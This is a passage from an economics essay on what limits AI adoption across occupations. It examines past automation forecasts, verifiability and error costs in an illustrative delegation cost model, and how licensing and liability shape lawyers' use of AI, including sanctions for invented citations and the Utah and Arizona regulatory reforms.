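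The physical barrier affects 94% of the work in elementary occupations such as labouring and cleaning, and 90% in agriculture. In office jobs the most common barrier is access, which affects 64% of professionals' work and 74% of managers'. Accountability affects 45% of professionals' work but only 11% of clerks', and trust affects 50% of professionals' work and 18% of clerks'. Clerks also have by far the most work that agents could do completely. Agents could do 82% of managers' work at least partly, compared with 78% of clerks', but they could complete almost none of the managers' work alone.

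Robots might one day remove the physical barrier, and people might trust better models more. But greater intelligence doesn't give a model a medical licence or access to a hospital's records. If the index is right about the barriers, better models will let people in law, medicine and management delegate more parts of their tasks, while full delegation will depend on decisions by legislators, professional bodies and employers.

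These percentages are the opinions of language models, and they aren't very stable. The larger model put the delegable share of the world's work at 35% and the smaller one put it at 51%. When the researchers told the larger model that it was a coding agent, the share of tasks it considered at least partly delegable rose from 38% to 57% in a test sample. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, found a similar problem with exposure labels, more than 20% of which changed when the researchers altered only the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The order of the occupations is much more reliable than the levels, since several methods agree on it.

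### What past forecasts got wrong

Many people read exposure scores as forecasts. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) objects that the scores measure only whether automation is feasible, and ignore the economic, legal and social factors that determine how likely it is and how soon it comes. We can check how much this matters by looking at similar forecasts from the past. A forecast can fail because the technology develops differently than expected, or because it arrives but people don't use it much.

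Forecasts of offshoring failed because companies mostly didn't move work abroad, even though they could have moved much of it. Massenkoff and McCrory recall a prominent study that estimated about a quarter of American jobs were vulnerable to offshoring. Ten years later, most of those jobs were still growing at a healthy rate. The best-known forecasts about AI, however, mainly misjudged what AI could do.

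In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on these labels to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated, based on how much dexterity, creativity and social skill it requires. Ten years later, exposure scores for language models ranked some of the same occupations in nearly the opposite order. The two columns measure different things, so only the order is comparable.

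| Occupation | Probability of automation, 2013 | Exposure (β), 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 4% | 0.83 |
| Public relations specialists | 18% | 0.81 |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | 0.82 |
| Dishwashers | 77% | 0 |
| Short-order cooks | 94% | 0 |
| Cement masons | 94% | 0 |

Frey and Osborne thought that creativity would protect writers from automation, and that machines would soon be able to do kitchen and construction work. Language models then learned to write, while robots remained clumsy. Nobody offered restaurants a machine that could cook and wash up as cheaply as their staff, so the error was about capability, not about restaurants' willingness to adopt. Total employment in the United States has grown since Frey and Osborne wrote, but they estimated what machines could do, not how many jobs would disappear, and the two decades in their forecast last until 2033.

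The economist Michael Webb (2020) measured how much the text of AI patents overlaps with descriptions of tasks. Clinical laboratory technicians, chemical engineers and optometrists scored near the top. The AI patents of the time were largely about recognising patterns and controlling processes, so his method measured the AI that companies had already invented. His scores barely correlate with the Agent Delegability Index (0.11), which again suggests an error about what AI would be able to do.

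Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans (2021) did much better. They linked ten applications of AI, such as image recognition and language modelling, to 52 human abilities, and scored each occupation by the abilities it needs. Financial examiners and actuaries ranked near the top, and dancers and fitness trainers ranked near the bottom. Their score correlates at 0.89 with the Agent Delegability Index, and Suh and Oh found that a score modelled on it goes with higher AI use in Korea. They published it more than a year before ChatGPT, so this is a success for the capability view. But the ranking mostly places mental work above physical work, and it doesn't predict when adoption will happen.

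Frey and Osborne put the probability of automation for heavy-truck drivers at 79%. In December 2016, White House economists used the share of each job that consists of driving to estimate that automated vehicles might threaten or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million American jobs. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, there were about 1.7 million heavy-truck drivers in 2016 and about 2.1 million in 2024. Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston only in the spring of 2025. Texas had allowed driverless vehicles since 2017, so the law did not cause the eight-year delay. The main reason was that driving safely in rare and unexpected situations proved much harder than driving on an ordinary day.

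**Surveys of AI researchers.** In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. The median answers were 2026 for writing a high-school essay, 2027 for driving a truck and about 2050 for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. ChatGPT could write the essay in 2022, and AI systems reached the top Putnam scores in 2025. The researchers were much too cautious about mathematics and somewhat too cautious about writing, but their date for trucks still looks reasonable. They were predicting what AI would be able to do, not when schools or haulage firms would use it.

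A later survey by the same group shows how hard it is to predict the automation of jobs from the automation of tasks. In 2023, 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put full automation of every occupation at 2116. For both questions, respondents were told to consider when this would be feasible and to disregard adoption. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every occupation. The 69-year gap suggests that the researchers saw something in jobs that they didn't think of when they considered tasks.

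**Hinton and the radiologists.** Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, made the opposite mistake. At a conference in Toronto in October 2016, he said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. He used no formal method, but extrapolated from how quickly neural networks were learning to recognise images. The ten years have now passed. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology, and the *New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

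Hinton was partly right about capability, since software came to match radiologists in tests on a number of specific findings. But radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and decide which scans a patient needs, and hospitals have so far used the software mostly as an aid. Hinton mistook one task for the whole job. A score built from separate tasks avoids that error, but it still leaves out who is allowed to do the work. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño use radiology as their example of the accountability barrier, because a model can speed up report writing but a licensed radiologist has to read the images and sign the report.

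## The view that cheap errors and easy checking decide

People seem not to use Claude to authorise drug refills. The task is simple, so capability doesn't explain this. Perhaps, before handing over work, people consider how much harm a mistake would do and whether they would notice it in time.

These are two different properties of a task. *Error tolerance* is how little harm an undetected mistake does. *Verifiability* is how cheaply, quickly and reliably somebody can check whether an output is correct. All four combinations exist:

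| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost little | The wording of an email to a colleague | A summary of 200 customer reviews |
| Mistakes cost a lot | The account number on a large bank transfer | A decision to take a child into care |

Checking a summary of reviews requires reading the reviews, but a slightly wrong summary rarely hurts anyone. A wrong account number can send a large payment to the wrong person, but a clerk can check it against the invoice in seconds. In child protection, mistakes can do serious harm and are also hard to detect. *The Institutional Window* (2026) rates social work as the least verifiable of the five occupations it compares, because social workers document a great deal but can rarely trace an outcome back to a particular decision.

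Error tolerance also depends on how an output is used. A programmer can test the same piece of code equally well for a hobby website and for an insulin pump, but a bug in the pump can kill somebody.

### Tasks that are easy to check are easier to train on

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a program rewards the good attempts, so the program needs an automatic way to tell good attempts from bad. Wei lists five conditions for this training to work well. People must agree on what a good solution is, each check must take seconds, many checks must be able to run at once, the results must closely track the real quality of the solutions, and the checks must rank solutions rather than just pass or fail them.

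A sudoku meets most of these conditions, since it takes a long time to solve and a moment to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Some claims take far longer to check than to make. Finding out whether a diet of bison and broccoli is healthy, for example, would take years. Wei adds that people can make a task more verifiable by preparing for it. Reading a stranger's code for mistakes is tedious, but with a good set of test cases a computer can check any number of solutions quickly.

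In the short essay *Verifiability*, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy compares AI with the computers of the 1980s, which automated work that people could specify step by step, such as bookkeeping. He argues that neural networks can automate work that people can verify, provided that the model can start again after each attempt, make many attempts, and receive an automatic reward. He thinks this is why models improve so quickly at mathematics and code but lag at work that mixes strategy, context and common sense. METR's finding that models do best where a computer can check the answer fits this view well.

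Verifiability therefore affects adoption both when a company trains the model and when somebody uses it. This makes its effect hard to separate from that of capability. Programmers may have adopted AI early because models write good code or because tests catch bad code, but models write good code partly because they were trained using tests. Some tasks are easy to check at only one of these stages. A company can train a diagnostic model on old cases whose outcomes doctors already know, but a doctor can't look up the outcome for today's patient. A marketing manager can accept or reject a slogan in seconds, but other managers might disagree, which makes it difficult to train a model to write slogans.

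Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks, and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. But Wei also points out that researchers rarely build benchmarks that are hard to score, so we would hardly notice if AI also became good at tasks that are hard to verify. Writing seems to be one such task. Wei gives an essay as an example of something hard to verify, since it can take longer to fact-check than to write. Yet Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) report in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that writing was the most common activity for which American workers used AI in earlier rounds of their survey. This is probably partly because small errors, such as a clumsy sentence in an email, do little damage. People also often know the facts already when they ask AI to write something up, so they can check the result much more easily than a stranger could.

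### Delayed feedback

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn the idea into an economic model with two costs for each task. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify depends on people:

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay / experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether the work was right. It is milliseconds for code that doesn't compile and years for a venture capital investment. Experience shortens the delay, because an expert can often see that something will fail before it does. But experts are expensive. If a checker with twice the experience takes half as long but earns three times as much, each check costs 50% more.

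AI takes over a task when automating it costs less than the human wage, and people can afford to check the work when checking costs less than somebody will pay for it. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones. Tasks that are cheap to automate are in the "safe industrial zone" if people can afford to check them and in the "runaway risk zone" if they can't. Tasks that are still expensive to automate divide in the same way. More computing power makes more tasks cheap to automate but doesn't make people check faster, so Catalini and colleagues expect the runaway risk zone to grow.

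Catalini and colleagues use the model to explain early adoption, which clustered in chat, images and short pieces of code, where a person can check the output in seconds. The explanation fits the facts, but they don't estimate the model from data, and AI was also unusually good at all three. The formula probably overstates the importance of delay too. It multiplies the whole waiting time by the wage, as if an investor had to be paid to watch one company for seven years. They argue that the investor remains responsible for the outcome throughout, but an investor can wait for twenty outcomes at once.

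### Slow diffusion where errors are dangerous

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the consequences of errors. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or which child is at risk of maltreatment. Most of these still rely on decades-old statistical methods, mainly regression with a few hand-picked inputs. More complex methods are rare, and none of the listed uses involve transformers, the type of network behind language models. They think safety is a major reason, because developers can't easily test a complex model for everything that will happen in use.

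Their example is Epic's sepsis tool, which hospitals adopted even though a missed case of sepsis can be fatal. The checking failed, because Epic's own validation didn't show how often the tool would be wrong.

Dangerous errors also slow product development. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, became better than any human at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, as better software allowed more realistic driving and that driving produced better data. This process took more than two decades because companies could extend the driving only a little at a time without endangering people.

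The list of 50 uses is weaker evidence than it appears, because agencies may keep regression simply because complex models predict hardly any better for these purposes, or because nobody has replaced the old software. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that regulators, such as the Food and Drug Administration for medical devices, often enforce the caution they describe, so part of their argument concerns the law. They predict that slow diffusion will remain the norm wherever errors have serious consequences.

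### A rule for delegation

We can put these ideas into a simple rule. Let h be the cost of a person's time for a task, e_h the person's error rate, and L the loss from an error that nobody catches. The expected cost of doing the task oneself is:

h + e_h × L

Delegation costs a for the AI and v for checking its work. The AI makes an error with probability e_a. The checker catches it with probability d and does the task again by hand, at cost h, or misses it, at cost L. The expected cost of delegating is:

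a + v + e_a × (d × h + (1 − d) × L)

The numbers in the following two examples are invented for illustration.

| | Coding task | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Person's time (h) | 50 | 50 |
| Person's error rate (e_h) | 5% | 3% |
| Loss from an uncaught error (L) | 200 | 100,000 |
| AI (a) | 1 | 1 |
| Checking (v) | 5 | 40 |
| AI's error rate (e_a) | 20% | 3% |
| Chance of catching an AI error (d) | 95% | 70% |
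| **Cost of doing it oneself** | **60** | **3,050** |
| **Cost of delegating** | **17.5** | **about 942** |

For the coding task, delegation costs 1 + 5 + 0.2 × (0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 200) = 17.5. As expected, delegation is much cheaper even though the AI is wrong four times as often as the programmer, because checking costs little and catches nearly every error. For the diagnosis, delegation costs 1 + 40 + 0.03 × (0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 100,000), or about 942. This is less than a third of the cost of leaving it to the doctor, which is surprising because diagnosis is supposed to be work that people shouldn't delegate.

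The reason is that doctors make mistakes too, and L multiplies their mistakes as well as the AI's. When L is very large, the cost of everybody's time hardly matters, and delegation is cheaper whenever

e_a × (1 − d) < e_h

In the example, 0.9% of delegated diagnoses end in an uncaught AI error, while the doctor alone is wrong in 3% of cases. With these checks, the AI could be wrong in 10% of cases, more than three times as often as the doctor, before delegation cost more. High stakes make it more important to choose the more accurate method, but they do not by themselves favour the human.

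Other high-stakes industries have automated. The MIT Industrial Performance Center (2026), discussing how people might oversee generative AI, notes that airline pilots and utility operators already supervise automated systems. So if hospitals are slow to delegate diagnoses, something other than the stakes must explain it.

### Weak checks and unknown error rates

The catch rate is one candidate, because people are often bad at noticing that an AI is wrong. *The Institutional Window* cites an experiment in which inexperienced readers rated mammograms with an AI's suggestion in front of them. The share they rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the suggestion was wrong. Their catch rate was about 0.2, well below the 0.7 in the example. At that rate, delegating the diagnosis costs about 2,440. That is still less than 3,050, but the AI's error rate now has to stay below 4% instead of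 10%.

Hospitals may also not know the AI's error rate, and after the sepsis tool they could reasonably doubt the figure its maker reports. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 90% chance that the AI errs in 3% of cases, as its maker reports, and a 10% chance that it errs in half of them. The expected error rate is then 7.7%. With a catch rate of 0.7, delegation costs about 2,350 and is still the better choice. With a catch rate of 0.2, it costs about 6,200, twice as much as leaving the diagnosis to the doctor. High stakes alone can't justify caution, but weak checks combined with an uncertain error rate can.

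The rule also assumes that an uncaught error causes the same loss whoever made it, and that one party bears all the costs. In practice, the person who delegates may bear much more or much less of the loss, depending on liability. The rule leaves out the cost of installing the software and reorganising the work, and it doesn't cover augmentation, which is how most firms use AI today.

### When workers decide how carefully to check

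*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models the same choice in more detail. Workers in the model decide whether to delegate and how hard to check, and each additional bit of checking effort catches fewer errors than the last. A worker who finds an error redoes the task and may get it wrong again, which the simple rule ignores. Including this would add 1.9 to the cost of delegation in the coding example and 63 in the diagnosis example, but it would not change either result.

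In Huang and colleagues' model, every worker ends up working by hand, delegating and checking, or delegating without checking. Workers switch abruptly because if delegating one task is worth it, delegating all similar tasks is too. A tiny improvement in the AI or in a worker's ability to check can therefore move that worker from no delegation to full delegation. A sector could still change gradually, since its workers differ and would switch at different times. The switch also becomes smoother for each worker when the model makes each further bit of delegation more burdensome than the last.

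They also give the worker and the employer different stakes. In their main numerical example, a worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 more than failure to the worker, who therefore loses 10% of that, or 1.4, on average by delegating without checking. A worker who is poor at checking will delegate, without checking, any task that takes more than 1.4 of effort. Success is worth 26 more than failure to the employer, who loses 2.6 on average and gets back only 30% of the effort saved. That is at most 1.5, because no task in the example takes more than 5 of effort. So the employer always loses from unchecked delegation, even though the worker may rationally prefer it. A somewhat better AI can make this worse, because more workers who check badly may then stop doing the work themselves.

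Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with data from one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. They counted a case as correct only if the reading matched the experts' on all 14 possible findings. The clinician alone got 17 cases right (44.7%), the AI alone 14 (36.8%), and the clinician with AI 15 (39.5%). The clinician also took about a third less time with AI than without it. This implies a catch rate of only about 0.09, but that estimate rests on a one-case difference between the clinician with AI and the AI alone, so it is useful only as an illustration.

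### Evidence from actual use

There is little evidence that the seriousness of errors or the difficulty of checking AI's output determines AI use. The natural measure of error tolerance is workers' answers to an O*NET question about how serious the result would usually be if they made a mistake that was "not easily correctable". Singulariki's *Consequence of Error*, which reproduces the data, lists ratings for 894 occupations, with an average of 3.03 out of 5. No published study appears to test whether occupations with higher ratings use AI less.

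Such a study would have to account for the fact that jobs where errors do serious harm are often physical. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) uses agent configurations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to score how far agents have spread into each occupation. Oral surgeons score low, as they would if the risk of serious errors slowed adoption, but so do tire builders. Management analysts score high, although it can take years to find out whether their advice was good, which fits poorly with the argument about delayed feedback.

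*Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026) shows how much this overlap can matter. Across 754 American occupations, those with more hazards, harsher surroundings, more repetition and less freedom to make decisions had lower AI exposure. The link shrank after Yu adjusted for physical demands, wages and required preparation, and for exposure to language models it was no longer clearly different from zero. Yu studied exposure rather than use, and hazards at work rather than the consequences of mistakes, but a simple comparison of AI use in safe and dangerous jobs would also fail to separate danger from these other job characteristics.

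The best data on actual use come from Bick and colleagues, who showed American workers the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which they did and which they used AI for. Exposure scores explained between 7% and 44% of the variation in use across tasks, depending on the score, so more than half of the variation remains unexplained. Use was lowest in personal services and in tasks that involve manual work or direct contact with people or equipment. Bick and colleagues conjecture that responsibility or liability may limit use where such work involves care or safety.

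Two of their other results don't fit the view well. Clerical workers use AI less than their exposure would predict, although many of their mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot. Bick and colleagues suspect that modest technical skills, compliance rules and data privacy hold them back. People doing the same task also differ greatly in whether they use AI, and no task has an adoption rate above 70%. The average harm from an error in a task can't explain why one worker uses AI for it and another doesn't. Differences in workers' ability to check its output might, as in the model by Huang and colleagues, but experience with AI seems to matter as well, since workers who have used it for longer use it for more of their tasks.

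*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) compares employment in occupations that mostly carry out work with employment in those that mostly judge it. If AI carries out work but people still check it, the first group should shrink faster in sectors that use more AI. Data from 2022 to 2025 show this pattern when AI use is measured by the share of firms using it in 2017, but not when firms are weighted by employment. The paper calls the evidence weak, and couldn't separate AI use from the use of other software.

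A better test would compare tasks. The O*NET rating covers a whole occupation, so a surgeon's letters have the same rating as the surgeon's operations. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026), a survey of how accurate people want AI to be, recommends that future studies record both use and perceived risk for each task.

### Automated checks and missing checks

One objection is that checking can be automated, so how easily a sector's work can be checked is not fixed. If a set of tests costs 500 to write and almost nothing to run, checking one output costs about 500, but checking a thousand costs about 0.50 each. On this view, sectors with large volumes of similar work could become easy to check once somebody pays for the tests, and their place in the ranking would change.

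Automated checks have limits, though. In an essay on verification, Alperen Keles argues that a test covers only what a person has decided to test, and that two people would not write the same tests for the same system. Using a second AI as the checker avoids some of the work of writing tests, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the two AIs may share blind spots. Suppose an AI makes errors in 20% of tasks, and a second AI would catch 90% of those errors if the two models' mistakes were independent. Then 2% of tasks would contain an uncaught error. If the models shared a blind spot for half of the errors, 11% would. The user may not notice the difference, because the second AI has approved every output with an uncaught error.

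People can also deploy AI without checking it. By the simple rule, checking is worthwhile only if

v < e_a × d × (L − h)

In the coding example, checking costs 5 and saves 28.5. If an uncaught error cost 70 instead of 200, checking would save only 3.8, so using the output unchecked would be cheaper. Ease of checking therefore matters little where errors do little harm, which helps explain why people ask AI for summaries they will never compare with the originals.

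Unchecked use of AI is more worrying when errors are expensive and somebody other than the user pays for them. Catalini and colleagues argue that competition will push firms towards unchecked use, and cite evidence that employees already use AI without telling their managers. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, raises the possibility that startups or lightly regulated countries will adopt AI early and outcompete the cautious, as Uber did with taxis. In the diagnosis example, checking costs 40 and saves about 2,100 if the person who delegates bears the whole loss. If that person bears only 1% of the loss, checking saves them about 20, so their cheapest choice is to delegate without checking. The law largely determines how much of the loss they bear.

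## The view that licences and liability decide, and the case of legal services

Licensing and liability may explain why some sectors adopt AI faster than others. Doctors and lawyers need a licence, must sign much of what they produce, and answer to courts and professional bodies for their mistakes. Programmers need no licence and can publish most software without anyone's approval. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah’s AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026), teams of AI agents can build entire software projects by themselves "only because software development is relatively unregulated".

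Drug refills illustrate this view well. Models can write them, yet people hardly seem to use Claude for them. Utah has since let one company's AI tool renew prescriptions, but had to waive its licensing rules first. The danger of errors doesn't explain such cases well, since high stakes alone aren't a reason to prefer a human.

### Four legal mechanisms

The law can hold back AI in four ways, which affect different parts of the adoption curve.

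*Approval before sale* means a regulator must accept a product before anyone can sell it, as with many medical devices. This delays the start of adoption, and the maker may need a new approval after a large change, which is awkward for a product that improves every few months.

*Licences* reserve certain acts for qualified people. In Utah, for example, only licensed members of the Bar may practise law, which includes applying the law to other people's circumstances to advise them or draft documents for them. Such rules restrict who may provide a service, but usually not which tools they use. A lawyer can therefore use AI to draft a client's will, but a company that sells an AI will-writer directly to the public may be breaking the law.

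*Required signatures* make a named person vouch for an output. AI can do all the work before the signature, but people can only sign as fast as they can read. A lawyer who needs 20 minutes to check a short filing can sign at most 24 in an eight-hour day, however quickly the AI writes them.

*Liability* determines who pays when something goes wrong. It doesn't forbid any way of working, but it changes how much each one costs the person who chooses it.

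Licensing and signature requirements limit what professionals can delegate to AI but barely restrict using it as an aid. If the law is the main obstacle to adoption, regulated professions would be expected to use AI heavily as an aid and delegate little to it. Surveys that record only whether a firm uses AI can't test this, because they don't distinguish between the two uses.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) tries to measure the legal obstacles by having a language model score each task twice. The first score is the share of the task that AI could complete with no barriers, and the second takes account of licensing, liability and privacy rules, as well as whether AI would pay for itself. The gap between the two therefore doesn't show how much is due to the law.

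### Unequal liability

In the diagnosis example, leaving the work to the doctor costs 3,050 on average and delegating it to the AI costs 942. These figures assume that whoever makes the choice bears the whole loss from any error. But a patient who sues usually has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, which is the care a competent colleague would have given. A doctor can meet that standard and still be wrong, in which case the patient bears the loss. Doctors who follow an AI may have less protection. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (2026) notes that liability law tends to favour following the standard of care over an AI's recommendation.

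Suppose that a hospital bears only a tenth of the loss from a doctor's error, but all of the loss from an AI's error. Delegation still costs the hospital 942, but leaving the diagnosis to the doctor now costs it only:

50 + 0.03 × 0.1 × 100,000 = 350

Delegating to the AI would therefore cost the hospital nearly three times as much, so it keeps the doctor. Counting everyone's losses, keeping the doctor is about 2,100 worse per diagnosis than delegating, and patients bear the difference. The hospital would delegate only if it bore more than about 30% of the loss from human errors, or if the AI's error rate fell from 3% to about 1%. A better model could therefore overcome unequal liability, but only if it were about three times as accurate as the doctor.

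The tenth is an invented number, and the real shares vary with the country, the kind of harm and the insurance. But professionals do seem to reason this way. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) reports that interviewees in several fields worried about lawsuits, their licences and their reputations. One said that judges might avoid AI because a wrong decision could hurt them when they next run for office. Some AI companies promise to compensate law firms for a chatbot's errors, but that would not restore a lost licence. Many interviewees also complained that AI tools fit badly into their existing work, so liability was not their only reason for hesitating.

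### How lawyers use AI

Legal services are a useful test of this view because much of the work is reading and writing, which models do well, and because the rules cover only part of it. No rule reserves legal research for humans or stops a lawyer from drafting with AI, but advising clients and representing them in court require a licence. If the rules decide how quickly AI is adopted, lawyers should have adopted it quickly for research and drafting, while AI products that advise the public should be rare.

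Lawyers have adopted AI quickly. 8am (2026), which sells software to law firms, surveyed 1,300 legal professionals and found that 69% use general-purpose AI for work, up from 31% a year earlier, and that 42% use AI tools made for legal work. In June, Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) reported an even higher rate among more than 700 lawyers, and use was also high in small firms.

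AI adoption is lower among law firms than among their lawyers. In the 8am survey, 46% of firms had introduced general-purpose AI, and the ABA Journal gives 58% for firms with 20 or more lawyers. Both figures are below the 69% for individuals, so some individuals must be using AI that their firm hasn't introduced. The information company Thomson Reuters found a similar figure for firms (55%), according to the NY Daily Record (2026). Almost half of the Thomson Reuters respondents came from firms with ten lawyers or fewer.

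Lawyers' use of AI is growing in the tasks that the rules do not restrict. Law360's *The 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which surveyed 506 lawyers between November and January, found double-digit growth over the previous year in the use of AI for legal research, summarising documents, creating documents and correspondence. All four companies sell software, news or research tools to lawyers, and lawyers who are interested in AI were probably more likely to answer, so the true rates of use may be lower, though these biases cast less doubt on the rapid growth.

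Professional guidance permits this use under conditions. According to the D.C. Bar, an American Bar Association opinion says that before entering a client's information into an AI tool, lawyers must find out whether anyone outside the firm could see it. They also remain responsible for checking the output.

### Penalties for invented citations

Language models sometimes invent court decisions, and judges punish lawyers who cite them. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of cases in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on such material. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal AI company. It had listed 1,398 in May, so it has grown by roughly five cases a day. Many of the cases involve people without a lawyer, and a few involve judges. Lawyers were involved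 in 14 of the American cases in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by early October, according to Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026).

The penalties can be heavy. ComplexDiscovery reports that one Oregon lawyer's AI-related sanctions and costs came to $109,700. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that Ohio's supreme court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer in November. The lawyer had been dishonest about citing four invented cases, but also neglected clients and broke other rules.

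The threat of such penalties hasn't stopped lawyers from adopting AI. The United States has about 1.3 million lawyers, so the risk to any one of them is small even with 361 decisions. A careful lawyer can reduce it further by looking up every citation, which takes a few minutes per case. Specialised legal research products still need checking because they also hallucinate, at rates of 17% to 33% in a 2025 study cited in the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Liability seems to affect how carefully lawyers use AI more than whether they use it, though the growing number of cases suggests that many still don't check citations.

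### Advice without a lawyer

The rules against the *unauthorised practice of law* are a bigger obstacle for companies that want to advise the public. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes Upsolve, a nonprofit that trained volunteers to help New Yorkers respond to debt-collection lawsuits. More than 70% of defendants in such lawsuits lose because they never respond. Upsolve asked a federal court to protect it from the state's practice rules and won, but an appeals court overturned the decision. An AI system could easily give the same help, and would face the same legal risk. LegalZoom, which automates simple legal documents, has fought over these rules in at least four states since 2011 and had to change how it operated, but it is still in business.

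Prosecutions are rare. In a draft report, a committee of the Utah Supreme Court (2026) points out that nobody tries to shut down tax software, even though it applies the law to a user's circumstances and so meets some states' definition of legal practice. The committee still thinks the risk of prosecution or a lawsuit deters investors, developers and legal aid providers.

Licensing has not deterred consumers from using AI for legal work. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports that two studies found signs of AI writing in over 18% of the court filings of people who represent themselves, and that the share has risen every year since ChatGPT came out. Software that detects AI writing makes mistakes, so the exact share is uncertain. People may represent themselves without a licence, and a general-purpose chatbot will answer their legal questions although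 nobody authorised it to give legal advice.

A pending case in Illinois may decide whether OpenAI is responsible for such advice. The insurer Nippon Life is suing OpenAI for practising law without a licence, among other things. It alleges that a woman who had settled a disability claim asked ChatGPT about her lawyer's advice that she couldn't reopen it. She then dismissed her lawyers and used the chatbot to write more than 60 court filings, one of which cited an invented case. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a tool that helps people get access to justice, and that it can't have the knowledge or intent that some of the other claims require.

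The rules have therefore not kept people from getting legal advice from AI, and the prediction that such advice would be rare is wrong, at least for chatbots. But the rules may have reduced the supply of specialised products, which could be safer than a general chatbot because their makers could check them against local law.

### What Utah and Arizona found

Two American states relaxed their rules on legal services in 2020. Arizona let people who are not lawyers own law firms. Utah set up a *sandbox*, a scheme that exempted approved companies from the ownership rule, the rule that only lawyers may practise law, or both. If these rules were the main obstacle, new kinds of legal service should have appeared.

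After Arizona changed who may own a law firm, the number of firms operating under the new rules grew, though not mainly through AI. *Legal Innovation After Reform* (Engstrom, Ricca and Knowlton, 2025) counts 19 of these firms in 2022 and 136 in April 2025. An increasing share of them work on personal injury and mass lawsuits, according to the same researchers' *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* (Stanford Law School, 2025). Some AI companies have also used the new rules. The startup Eudia received its approval in June 2025 (Law360, *Legal AI Startup Eudia Launches Law Firm In Arizona*). But the rules that changed concern ownership, and an AI company still can't assume that its software may advise clients without a lawyer.

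Utah's sandbox is the better test, because it could waive the practice rule itself. Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel (2025) found in *An Interim Evaluation of Utah’s Legal Regulatory Sandbox* that companies in the sandbox had provided 76,216 services by January 2024. Lawyers, their staff or form-filling software under a lawyer's supervision provided about four fifths of these. Only one company received permission to work with little or no involvement from lawyers, and it withdrew without serving any clients. Consumers made nine complaints about harm, or one for every 8,468 services. Nobody collects comparable figures for ordinary lawyers, so it is unclear how reassuring this rate is.

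Utah removed the rule and AI lawyers did not appear, but the timing makes this much weaker evidence against the view that rules decide than it first seems. The sandbox opened in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, and the committee thinks AI only became good enough for complex legal tasks in 2025. By then Utah had narrowed the conditions for entry, and the number of companies had dropped from 39 to 11. Some companies had also stayed away because a service that is legal only in Utah has too few customers. The sandbox shows that removing a rule achieves little before the technology works, but it does not show what would happen if a large state removed the rule now.

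England and Wales might offer a better test because they reserve only certain legal activities for licensed lawyers and let anyone give legal advice. If rules on who may practise law matter as much as their critics believe, specialised AI legal advice should be more common there than in the United States.

### Slow without strict rules, fast with them

The view also doesn't fit the ranking of sectors well. Finance is heavily regulated and retail is not, but in the Census figures for May 2026, finance and insurance firms are more than twice as likely to use AI as retailers. Restaurants don't need a regulator's approval to use a chatbot either, yet few use AI. These comparisons don't refute the view, because they count any use of AI, while the legal rules mainly restrict delegating work to it. But they show that light regulation isn't enough to make a sector adopt AI quickly.

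The EU's AI Act sets special duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help judges interpret the law or employers choose staff. These duties can't directly explain why a European organisation is slow to adopt AI today, because they don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

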